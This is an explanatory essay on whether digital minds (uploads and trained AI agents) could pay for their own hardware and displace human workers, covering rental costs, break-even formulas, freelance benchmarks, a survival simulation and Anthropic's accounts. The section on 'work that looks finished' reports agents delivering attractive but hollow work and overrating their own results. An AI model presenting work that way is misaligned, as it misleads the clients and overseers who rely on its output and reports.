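# Digital minds as workers: whether they could support themselves and whether they could displace humans

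## Digital minds, wages and costs: the background

A digital mind is any mind that runs on computers and can do human work. The term covers both AI systems and software copies of particular people's brains, whether or not they are conscious. The two main economic questions are whether digital minds could earn enough to pay for the computers and electricity they run on, and whether they could take away humans' paid work, land, energy supplies, or share of the world's wealth.

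In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson explored both questions using the example of a contract lawyer whose mind already runs on a computer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of the lawyer. The original keeps the spouse and the job, while the copy has to start over, though it can draft contracts immediately. The copy can support itself if its fees cover its hardware and whatever else it needs to find life worth living. If the fees are well above that, it could even borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings. Other lawyers are threatened when the copying is repeated. A willing lawyer keeps making copies as long as the going rate exceeds a copy's expenses, and this pushes the rate down. Many of the previous lawyers lose their jobs, even though the total number of contract lawyers has risen.

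Whether digital minds could support themselves is a separate question from whether they could displace humans. A copy that costs $5 an hour to run and earns $6 supports itself, but whether it takes anyone's job depends on what humans charge for the same work. A copy that earns only $4 could still undercut them if its owner were willing to cover the loss. Displacement can also take several forms. A lawyer who loses her job might move into well-paid negotiating, or might find no work that pays enough to cover the rent. Humans might also be outbid for land and power, or live comfortably while owning a shrinking share of all wealth.

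### Uploads and trained AI

An upload, or emulation, is a digital mind made by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it on a computer. The method in Hanson's essay requires only an understanding of how each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell, or a cluster of cells) responds to its neighbours, and a record of every unit and connection in one brain. Hanson compared this to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language well can move a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works.

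*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, and uses "simulation" for one that only matches its outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary, which is not an emulation even if it imitates the person convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

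Today's AI developers train a large network rather than starting from a particular brain. They adjust the network's internal numbers using huge amounts of text, code and feedback until it performs well. In 1994, Hanson contrasted uploads with AI that programmers would have to write from scratch, which looked like the harder job. Training has blurred that contrast because, like uploading, it produces working software that its makers do not fully understand.

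For a firm that wants contracts drafted, it hardly matters whether an AI or an upload does the work. Both involve a large one-off expense, after which copies are cheap and the hardware is billed by the hour. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) compared this with the cost of raising a child in the United States, which was then $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, before the training that most professions require. A copy needs only a machine to run on, and making another is profitable as long as it can earn more than its upkeep. In a footnote to his essay, Hanson allowed that the hardware of 1994 might be enough for a slow AI contract lawyer.

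Uploads and AIs differ in what they cost to run and in who gets the money they earn. Sotala cites estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second for an upload running at human speed, and estimates as low as 10^11 for an AI, whose designers may use any method that works. An upload would have a human's wants, so it might turn down low pay. A trained AI's owner collects its earnings and decides what price to accept.

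### Where the question comes from

David Ricardo considered an early version of the question of whether digital minds could displace human workers in 1821, in a chapter on machinery added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had believed that machines benefit every class, but he changed his mind and argued that an owner who shifts capital from wages to a machine can keep the same profit while the economy supports fewer labourers.

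Hanson's 1994 essay supposed workers who, unlike Ricardo's machines, could do everything a labourer did, and whose numbers could grow as fast as factories made hardware. Hanson followed it with a growth model in which machines at first raise human wages and later lower them, and in 2016 with *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, or "ems". Holden Karnofsky drew on the book in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, which adds that a digital person can run faster when a deadline is near and slower when money is short.

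### How things stand in 2026

Trained AI already does paid work. Businesses rent AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision, for work such as writing software and handling customers' requests. Uploads are still far from being able to do paid work.

A scan has to start with the brain's wiring, and complete wiring maps, called connectomes, exist only for small animals. The newest, published in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly and includes 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly map. The largest human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues list at this resolution is a cubic millimetre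 of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. Experts had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

A working mind also requires more than a map of the brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. According to its own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team connected an existing model of about 140,000 neurons to an existing virtual body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to groom off simulated dust, and eats. But the simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and the engineers set by hand how strongly a given neuron turns the body.

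Neuroscientists were not impressed that Eon's virtual fly could walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the hybrid to walk too. If a worm's wiring can drive a fly's legs, a walking fly is weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, who co-wrote the emulation report, conceded that the emulation was not a full copy. For economic purposes, the worst gap is probably that it does not learn, since a copied lawyer who could not remember yesterday's negotiation would soon lose clients.

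*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report, says that brain emulation is held back more by a lack of experimental data than by hardware or algorithms. It considers emulations of animals with under a million neurons possible within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that simulating a human brain is a few decades away, and one of the emulation report's authors makes a similar guess in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

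The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a Stanford University plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. Functional MRI, one of the project's two imaging methods, measures blood oxygenation and flow and cannot pick out single neurons. The resulting model might predict brain activity very well and still be only a simulation.

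### What experts forecast

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as large as a typical human's. Under this definition, an AI that could do every job but had no subjective experience would not be a digital mind.

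The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that anyone will ever create one. The median probability that someone would create one by a given year was 4.5% for 2025. It rose to 20% for 2030, doubled to 40% for 2040, and reached 50% for 2050 and 65% for the end of the range, 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to come from machine learning.

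Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The breakdown by group supports this to some extent. For 2040, the median was about 50% among both digital minds researchers and AI experts, and 15% among professional forecasters. The gap is large, but it is weak evidence because there were only seven forecasters.

The survey asked how long digital minds would take to match a given number of humans in combined welfare capacity, assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Answers varied widely, and the mean for a billion humans was 89 years among respondents who thought that level reachable at all. These figures do not measure how many digital minds there would be, let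 alone how many workers, because one mind with an enormous capacity for welfare could match many humans.

The survey's most useful result for economics may be that 89% of respondents thought a conscious digital mind was unlikely to come before AI that matches humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. That partly reflects doubt that conscious machines will ever exist. Still, most of these respondents seem to expect AI with those abilities to arrive no later than conscious AI. If so, the dates above are, if anything, late for digital minds in the broader sense.

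### Wages and costs

Most of the argument about digital workers uses a few ideas from ordinary labour economics, and the example of the contract lawyer illustrates all of them. Dollar figures without a named source are invented.

The *marginal product* of labour is the extra output from one more worker or hour of work. Suppose a firm with ten lawyers finishes 100 contracts a week, and with eleven it finishes 106. The eleventh lawyer's marginal product is six contracts a week, worth $3,000 if clients pay $500 for each. The average of nearly ten contracts per lawyer is irrelevant to whether the firm should hire the eleventh.

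Competition pulls the wage towards that $3,000. If equally good lawyers earn $2,000 a week, a rival firm can offer one of them $2,500 and still gain $500, and then a third firm can outbid the second. Above $3,000, firms lose money on the last hire and cut back. A twelfth lawyer might add only five contracts, and because the lawyers are interchangeable, that lower figure then determines everyone's pay. Adding many copies therefore lowers wages even if no one gets worse at the job. Competition has less effect where one employer dominates or where workers coordinate. Hanson thought a family of copies might coordinate by deciding jointly how many of themselves to make, to keep their wages up.

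*Running cost* is the hourly cost of keeping one digital mind working: hardware rental, power, cooling and upkeep. *Full cost* adds a share of the one-off expense of scanning, training or development. The two can be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent mapping work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron, and their report's summary projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. Even at $1, mapping the wiring of one human brain would cost about $86 billion. Spread over a million copies, each working 20,000 hours (about ten years of full-time work), that is $4.30 an hour. If running cost is $2 an hour, the full cost is $6.30. At a wage of $5, existing copies would be worth running, but no investor who foresaw that wage would have paid for the scan. With ten million copies the full cost drops to $2.43, and the scan would be worth paying for at a $5 wage, provided the extra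 nine million copies did not push the wage down too.

The *subsistence wage* is the lowest wage on which a worker can stay alive and working. A human lawyer might need $15 an hour for food, rent and other necessities, while an upload might need $2 an hour for its hardware. Hanson instead sets the limit at the point where a further cut in living standards would reduce the worker's output, and so the wage, by so much that the wage could not cover even the reduced standard. Many workers would refuse wages close to this limit, so Hanson treats people's values as a separate limit on how far copying drives pay down.

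*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Suppose a company owns a server that can run either the lawyer or an engineer for the same electricity bill. If the engineer would earn the company $8 an hour after electricity, then running the lawyer for an hour costs the company $8 plus the electricity. Opportunity cost is the basis of comparative advantage, the usual reason for thinking that humans could keep some work even if machines were better at everything.

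Two inputs are *substitutes* if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and *complements* if it increases that demand. Copies of the contract lawyer are substitutes for human contract lawyers. They may well be complements to human negotiators, because if the price of drafting falls from $500 to $50, companies will attempt more deals and need people to negotiate them. The copies would stop being complements once they could negotiate too.

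## When a digital mind can pay for itself

A digital mind covers its running cost if *v* ≥ *c*, where *v* is what customers pay for an hour of its work, minus any other expenses of the job, and *c* is the cost of running it for that hour. A human's wage is a reasonable guess at *v* if the mind does the same job equally well, but human wages are not part of the condition.

Renting hardware usually costs much more than powering it. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI, draws up to 700 watts. If the card and its share of the server and cooling use one kilowatt, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, then power costs 10 cents an hour. Renting the card costs a few dollars an hour.

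### What an hour of hardware costs

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works out the rental cost of a computer from what its buyer could have done with the money instead. Suppose an investor buys a machine for $30,000, rents it out for a year and then sells it. At 8% interest, the same money would have earned $2,400 elsewhere. If machine prices fall by 30% a year, the resale brings in $21,000, a loss of $9,000. The purchase is therefore only worth making if the year's rent is at least $11,400. If rents were well above that, other investors would buy machines to rent out until rents came down. In general:

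yearly rental = price × (interest rate + yearly rate at which prices fall)

A machine that costs $11,400 a year costs $1.30 an hour if it runs for all 8,760 hours. If it runs one mind for only 2,000 hours a year, it costs $5.70 per working hour, so minds that keep human working hours would save money by sharing machines.

Falling computer prices are a cost even to an owner who never plans to sell. A copy of the contract lawyer might borrow $30,000 to buy its own computer. A year later, a newer copy could buy the same computer for $21,000 and charge lower fees because its loan is smaller. To compete on equal terms, the older copy would need to have paid off about $9,000 by then.

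The rent on a computer also depends on what else it could be used for. In Hanson's model, nobody builds digital workers while a computer earns more from ordinary computing than it would from replacing a labourer. Once replacing a labourer earns as much, investors fund digital workers and take their return out of the workers' wages. Investors can either own the minds or lend to minds that own themselves, and the break-even condition is the same in both cases.

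The formula leaves out wear. If one machine in twenty breaks down for good each year, that adds another 5% of a machine's price to its yearly cost, or 17 cents an hour. The model also assumes that manufacturers can supply new machines instantly, which was far from true in 2026.

An H100 card cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, not including a server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). The $30,000 in the example is therefore realistic, and the formula predicts a rent of about $1.30 an hour plus power and upkeep. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, a card rented out around the clock brings in $24,000 a year, or 80% of its purchase price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given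 figures with the same ratio for whole data centres, saying that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion to build and brings in about $40 billion a year, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*. Huang has an obvious interest in making the chips he sells look like a good investment, but the rental figures for single cards are consistent with his claim.

Servers, networking, power, staff and unrented hours explain part of the gap between $1.30 and $2.74. A shortage of chips probably explains much of the rest. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's finding that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%, and that even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent. If the owner of a $30,000 machine expected it to keep its value over the year, the formula would give a rent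 of only $2,400 a year, or 27 cents an hour. Owners can charge ten times that because customers want more chips than manufacturers have delivered.

Some chip rental prices fell late in the year. Renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that B300 contract prices fell 10% during November, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. One cause was that tighter US export rules left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese firms. But Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents chips out and was looking to rent more, said that large blocks of chips with fast networking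 were still getting more expensive, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

### What an upload would cost to run

Calculating an upload's running cost from a rental price requires an estimate of how many operations per second the upload needs. In 1994 Hanson assumed 10^15. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) gives 10^16 to 10^18 for the human brain, citing Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) and a 2020 Open Philanthropy report. Sotala's range for uploads, mentioned earlier, is 10^18 to 10^25.

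One common way to estimate the computing power needed to match a brain is to count signals at synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain's 86 billion neurons have very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, and a neuron fires perhaps once a second on average. That makes about 10^14 to 10^15 signals per second. If a program can handle each signal with one operation, 10^15 operations per second is about enough.

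The estimates differ so much mainly because they assume different levels of detail. If the timing of signals matters so much that the program has to update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal arrives, the total is 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. Learning requires more operations, because the program must also change the strength of the synapses. Modelling the chemistry inside each cell would raise the total by many more factors of ten. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so nobody knows how much of this detail an upload could leave out and still do work such as drafting contracts well.

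Another approach is to find a program that does the same job as a small part of the brain, such as the retina, and scale its computing needs up to the whole brain. This tends to give lower estimates, but they are for the computing needed to match what the brain does using any method that works, so they are a better guide to trained AI than to uploads, which have to reproduce the brain's own method.

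An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI. At the October rental price of $2.74 an hour, an upload running at human speed would cost the following.

| Operations per second | H100s needed | Cost per hour | Left over from a $30 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 | $27.26 |
| 10^16 | 10 | $27.40 | $2.60 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,740 | −$2,710 |

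On the lowest estimate, the upload supports itself easily. It could earn $1,200 by working 40 hours a week and pay $460 for the hardware to run for all 168. On the 10^16 estimate, it barely breaks even and could afford less than six minutes of free time for every hour of paid work. Small changes in the assumptions would raise its running cost above the $30 an hour it earns. It would cost $35.30 an hour at the advertised rate of $3.53, and $54.80 at the lower rate if its program used only half of the chips' capacity, which is common.

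At 10^18, the cost has to fall by a factor of 91 to reach $30, which takes about six and a half halvings. In Hanson's growth model, computer prices halve every two years, close to the 30% annual fall in the example above. At that pace, the upload would break even in about 13 years. At Sotala's highest figure, 10^25, it would take 30 halvings, or about 60 years. These dates look optimistic because rents rose over the past year.

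An upload that needs 10^18 FLOP/s would require chips that are more efficient as well as cheaper. The thousand H100s it would run on, with their servers and cooling, use about a megawatt, which costs $100 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The upload would lose money on electricity alone, even if its hardware were free. In his essay, Hanson imagined tiny mechanical computers that could run a brain at 260 times human speed on about 16 watts, but nobody has built one.

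Memory may be a bigger problem than operations. Hanson assumed that an upload would also need 10^15 bits of fast memory, which is 125 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding one upload would take about 1,560 of them and cost nearly $4,300 an hour, even if a single card could do all the arithmetic. A computer built for uploads would surely use cheaper memory and fewer processors, so the true cost should be well below that. But if Hanson's memory estimate is anywhere near right, $2.74 an hour is much too low.

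Trained AI has an advantage over uploads here because its developers can keep looking for ways to do a task with less computation. Restrepo treats this as a separate kind of progress from growth in the amount of computing available, and for AI it can outweigh a rise in rents. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips 2026) reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI developers bill, fell. The investor Gavin Baker's explanation, reported by Multiplayer.it, is that cheaper tokens make each GPU-hour more productive and so more valuable. An upload's operators can reduce computation only to the extent that they find parts of the brain model they can safely simplify. Until then, they pay to run the whole brain, including the parts that control walking, even when the upload is drafting a contract.

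### Running a mind faster

An upload running at ten times human speed does ten hours' work in an hour, but it needs ten times as many operations per second. Its earnings per clock hour rise from *v* to 10*v*, and its cost rises from *c* to 10*c*. A surplus of $2.60 in the 10^16 case becomes $26, and a loss of $2,710 in the 10^18 case becomes $27,100. Higher speed therefore multiplies a profit or a loss but doesn't turn one into the other. Ten copies at ordinary speed would do the same amount of work on the same amount of hardware.

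Speed helps if customers will pay extra for it. At the advertised rental price, the 10^16 upload costs $35.30 per hour of work and earns $30. If clients with urgent deals paid 20% more to get their contracts the same day, it would earn $36 and cover its cost.

Ten times as many chips may not make a mind ten times as fast, because the chips spend more time waiting for signals from each other. Hanson also pointed out that the first uploads would work mostly with ordinary humans, and with physical processes tuned to human speed, so the extra speed might not be worth the cost of the hardware. An uploaded lawyer who drafts a contract in six minutes may still wait two days for the client's comments. Hanson expected faster speeds to become more economical once whole communities of uploads adopted them.

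Training is a partial exception. A fast upload could read the textbooks of a new profession in weeks. This takes as much computation as reading them slowly, but the upload starts earning sooner and pays less interest on any money it borrowed to study. The saving is limited because, as Hanson notes, people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues.

### Paying back the one-off costs

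Whether anyone will pay to create a mind in the first place depends also on *F*, the one-off cost of scanning or training. An investor who could earn interest at rate *r* elsewhere will want at least *rF* a year from the project. If there are *N* copies, and *v* and *c* now stand for yearly amounts, the condition is:

*N* × (*v* − *c*) ≥ *rF*

Suppose *F* is $1 billion and *r* is 10%, so the copies together need to produce a surplus of $100 million a year. A copy that works 2,000 hours a year, earns $30 an hour and costs $10 an hour to run produces a surplus of $40,000 a year. The project therefore needs 2,500 copies.

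This minimum population depends heavily on the surplus per copy. With the running costs in the table, it would be about 1,830 copies at 10^15 operations per second and more than 19,000 at 10^16. At 10^18, no number of copies would be enough, because each one would add to the loss. The minimum depends just as much on the one-off cost. At a surplus of $40,000 per copy, it would take 215,000 copies to pay for the $86 billion brain map from the earlier example.

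The formula also assumes that the copies stay useful forever, because *rF* covers only the interest, not the original billion. The project would need about 4,070 copies if they became obsolete after ten years, and 27,500 if they became obsolete after one. An AI developer whose model faces a better rival within months is closer to the one-year case. An upload might last longer, since its owner can start again from a saved copy, but its professional knowledge would still go out of date.

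So far we have assumed that the wage stays at $30 an hour however many copies there are. Suppose instead that it falls by $1 for every 500 copies that enter the market. The 2,500 copies would then earn $25 an hour each and produce a surplus of only $75 million. An owner who controlled all the copying would get the largest surplus by running 5,000 copies at a wage of $20, and that surplus would be exactly the $100 million required.

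But if anyone may make copies, the number will rise above 5,000. At a wage of $20, one more copy can charge $19.99 and still earn nearly twice its running cost, and the others have to match its price. The billion dollars spent on the scan doesn't keep the price up, because that money has already been spent whether or not a particular copy works. Copying continues until there are 10,000 copies and the wage is $10. Each copy then earns just enough to cover its running cost, leaving nothing to repay the investors.

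Software companies have the same problem and solve it by charging well above the cost of making one more copy. Hanson expected uploads to do the same. In the example, the owner of the scan could charge a licence fee of $10 for every hour a copy works. A copy's total cost would then be $20 an hour, so competition would push the wage no lower than that. The fees from 5,000 copies would come to $100 million a year. A family of copies could get the same result without a fee by jointly limiting its numbers, though each member would have to give up the freedom to copy itself.

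Both arrangements depend on keeping control of every copy. Pirates who stole one could duplicate it, skip the fee and undercut the licensed copies at any wage above $10. Hanson warned that an upload who lost a single copy might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves.

A rival scan of another good contract lawyer would also cause trouble, even if it were legal. If the two owners competed on price, they would push the wage down towards $10. If each instead chose the most profitable number of copies given the number the other was running, each would run about 3,300 copies. The wage would then be about $16.70, and each owner would make about $44 million a year, less than half of what it needed. This market could support only one billion-dollar scan, so an investor who expected a second might not pay for the first.

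Something similar is already happening with AI. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, often without paying the developer. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared eleven such models with eight closed ones in September 2026 and found that completing a task with the cheapest suitable open model cost about a fifth as much as with a comparable closed model. That is roughly what one would expect if competition pushes the price of freely copied minds towards their running cost while closed developers charge more to recover their training costs. But some of the closed models may also cost more to run, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is markup.

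## What today's AI agents earn and what they cost

Developers publish the prices of using their AI models, but how much a model can earn is harder to measure. The most direct method is to give an AI agent a job that a human has already been paid to do, then judge whether a client would have accepted the agent's version.

### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), the average project was worth $632.60 and took a professional 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. The medians were $200 and 11.5 hours. Each agent receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then decide by majority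 vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced the test, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In the newest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, its Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which would probably score higher.

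These figures allow a rough check of whether the agents would break even. If an agent is paid only when its work passes, and it passes as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, its expected income per attempt is the pass rate times the average price. The costs are known only as upper limits. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, and set the caps so that most projects would finish below them.

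| Model | Pass rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending cap per attempt | Maximum cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | $949 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 | $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 | $800 |

If every attempt used its whole budget, Opus 4.8 would make about $3 per project and the other two would lose money. Fable 5 would break even if it spent $100 on average, which is quite possible under a $150 cap.

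An agent's profit also depends on which projects it takes. Half of them pay $200 or less, and Fable 5 could expect to earn at most $32 per attempt on those. But the Center for AI Safety found that pass rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly, so an agent should bid for large projects. At the same pass rate, a $2,000 project would bring in $316 on average and cost no more than $150 to attempt. However, clients willing to hire a freelancer that fails five times out of six would be hard to find.

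The spending caps leave out some costs that a working freelancer would have. The index excludes projects that require dealing directly with clients, so nobody had to win the work or discuss revisions. Someone also has to check the results. Fable 5 takes about 6.3 attempts to produce one acceptable project, so if an employee paid $30 an hour spends half an hour on each check, checking adds about $95 to the cost of each accepted project. Scale AI's own measure of cost savings also counts a failed project as saving nothing, even though the client has lost whatever the agent spent on it.

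### Work that looks finished

When Scale AI examined the early agents' failures, it found poor or amateurish quality in 45.6% of them, incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. A client would notice most of these quickly, but newer models can fail in ways that are harder to spot. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

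The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the checking with an AI judge that opened both versions of a project and compared them. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge passed far too many projects from newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human evaluators passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. An owner who trusted the judge would have expected GPT-5.5 to earn $113 per attempt instead of $40. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for choosing between agents, but not for deciding whether a client will pay.

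Agents also overrate their own work. In the newer tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision until the work was acceptable or the money ran out. This improved the results, but the same budget had to cover the extra rounds.

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that even a high score would not mean an agent could hold down a job, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Employees often have to work out what is wanted without the kind of brief a client gives a freelancer.

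In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a much vaguer assignment, which was to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes a month of his time. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties, produced the first issues, and proposed prices and a marketing plan. This is a lot of useful work from one instruction, but it doesn't show that the model can earn money until some sales reps subscribe.

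The cost of a task also varies widely between models. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. With the same saving on freelance projects, a $150 attempt would cost $7.50, and an agent could fail often and still make money. But OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting, which may have inflated the cost gap. The scores also include partial credit, and few clients pay for unfinished work.

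According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, and double that to run it 2.5 times as fast. A customer using the faster service therefore pays Anthropic five times as much per hour.

### Agents that have to earn their energy

In the freelance tests, an agent that loses money faces no consequences. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built simulated worlds in which an agent permanently stops operating when it runs out of energy. Each world had six identical agents, running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay active, plus 0.08 for each call to its model. Agents could gain new energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program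 checked the answers. Agents could also talk, vote, and give or lend each other energy.

In the 12 main worlds, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. Daily charges and model calls used about 3,840 units, so the agents earned roughly a quarter of what they used. Their starting energy covered most of the rest, and the average agent lasted 11 days.

There was enough work to support everyone. An agent used about 4.9 units of energy a day, so six needed 29, while the three daily puzzles were worth 70 in total. Solving one of the easiest puzzles every three days would have kept an agent going, but the agents averaged one puzzle every 13 days, and nearly all of those were the easiest kind. Poor organisation also wasted some opportunities. In half of these worlds the agents elected a member to hand out the puzzles, and in the other half the system assigned them at random. The worlds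 with an elected allocator averaged 2.7 fewer days when puzzles went unassigned, but energy was distributed more unequally in them.

The agents made 86 transfers of energy to each other. Of these, 34 went to an agent without enough energy for its next daily charge, and 30 of those kept the recipient alive for at least another day. But transfers only moved energy between agents, so they couldn't close the gap between what the group earned and what it spent.

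Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds without the instruction to survive, and every agent still ran out of energy. In another four worlds, where running out of energy had no effect, every agent lasted the full 25 days and there was only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. This is good evidence that a real budget changes how agents treat each other, at least in small groups running on these models.

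The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether agents could support themselves outside the simulation, because Zhang and Shang chose the prices. If each puzzle had paid four times as much, the same agents doing the same work would have roughly broken even. The 14 units for a puzzle aren't tied to what customers pay for security work, and the 3 units for a day aren't tied to what a server costs. The worlds also had no customers who could offer more work when prices fell, no new agents to compete, and no other occupation for an agent that was bad at puzzles.

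### Anthropic's accounts

AI companies' accounts use real prices and cover a vast number of tasks. Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, before selling shares to the public. In the first half of the year it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Anthropic's models therefore earned almost seven times what they cost to run.

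If serving Fable 5 costs Anthropic the same 15 cents or so per dollar of sales, a freelance attempt that costs a customer $150 costs Anthropic about $22 to run. An expected income of $100 would cover that more than four times over, even though a customer paying full price might lose money. This estimate is rough because Anthropic runs all its work on shared hardware and does not disclose how it divides the cost between serving customers and research.

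Covering the full cost is much harder. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the same six months, and Anthropic also had to pay for staff, marketing and the companies that resell its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $17 billion in revenue and $17.5 billion in operating expenses that quarter, an operating loss of $567 million. The quarter's net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge, unrelated to the cost of running AI, for the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares.

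Sacra puts Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of the year at $1.26 billion. Revenue in that period was about $33.3 billion, so the company covered roughly 96% of its full cost. It was much further from breaking even in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it had $4.5 billion in revenue and $9.7 billion in expenses that year. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited statement.

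Whether Anthropic broke even in the third quarter depends on what counts as a cost of its AI. Its operating loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. Sacra estimates that this short-notice capacity cost $5 billion.

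Training costs are harder to set aside. Models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would probably be extremely profitable for a few months and then lose customers to rivals' newer models. Under the break-even condition for one-off costs, the copies therefore have less than a year to repay much of the investment. When OnlyCFO counted half of research and development as a cost of serving customers, the share of revenue left after those costs fell to about 55% in the first half of the year. OnlyCFO acknowledges that half is an arbitrary choice, but some such adjustment is surely needed.

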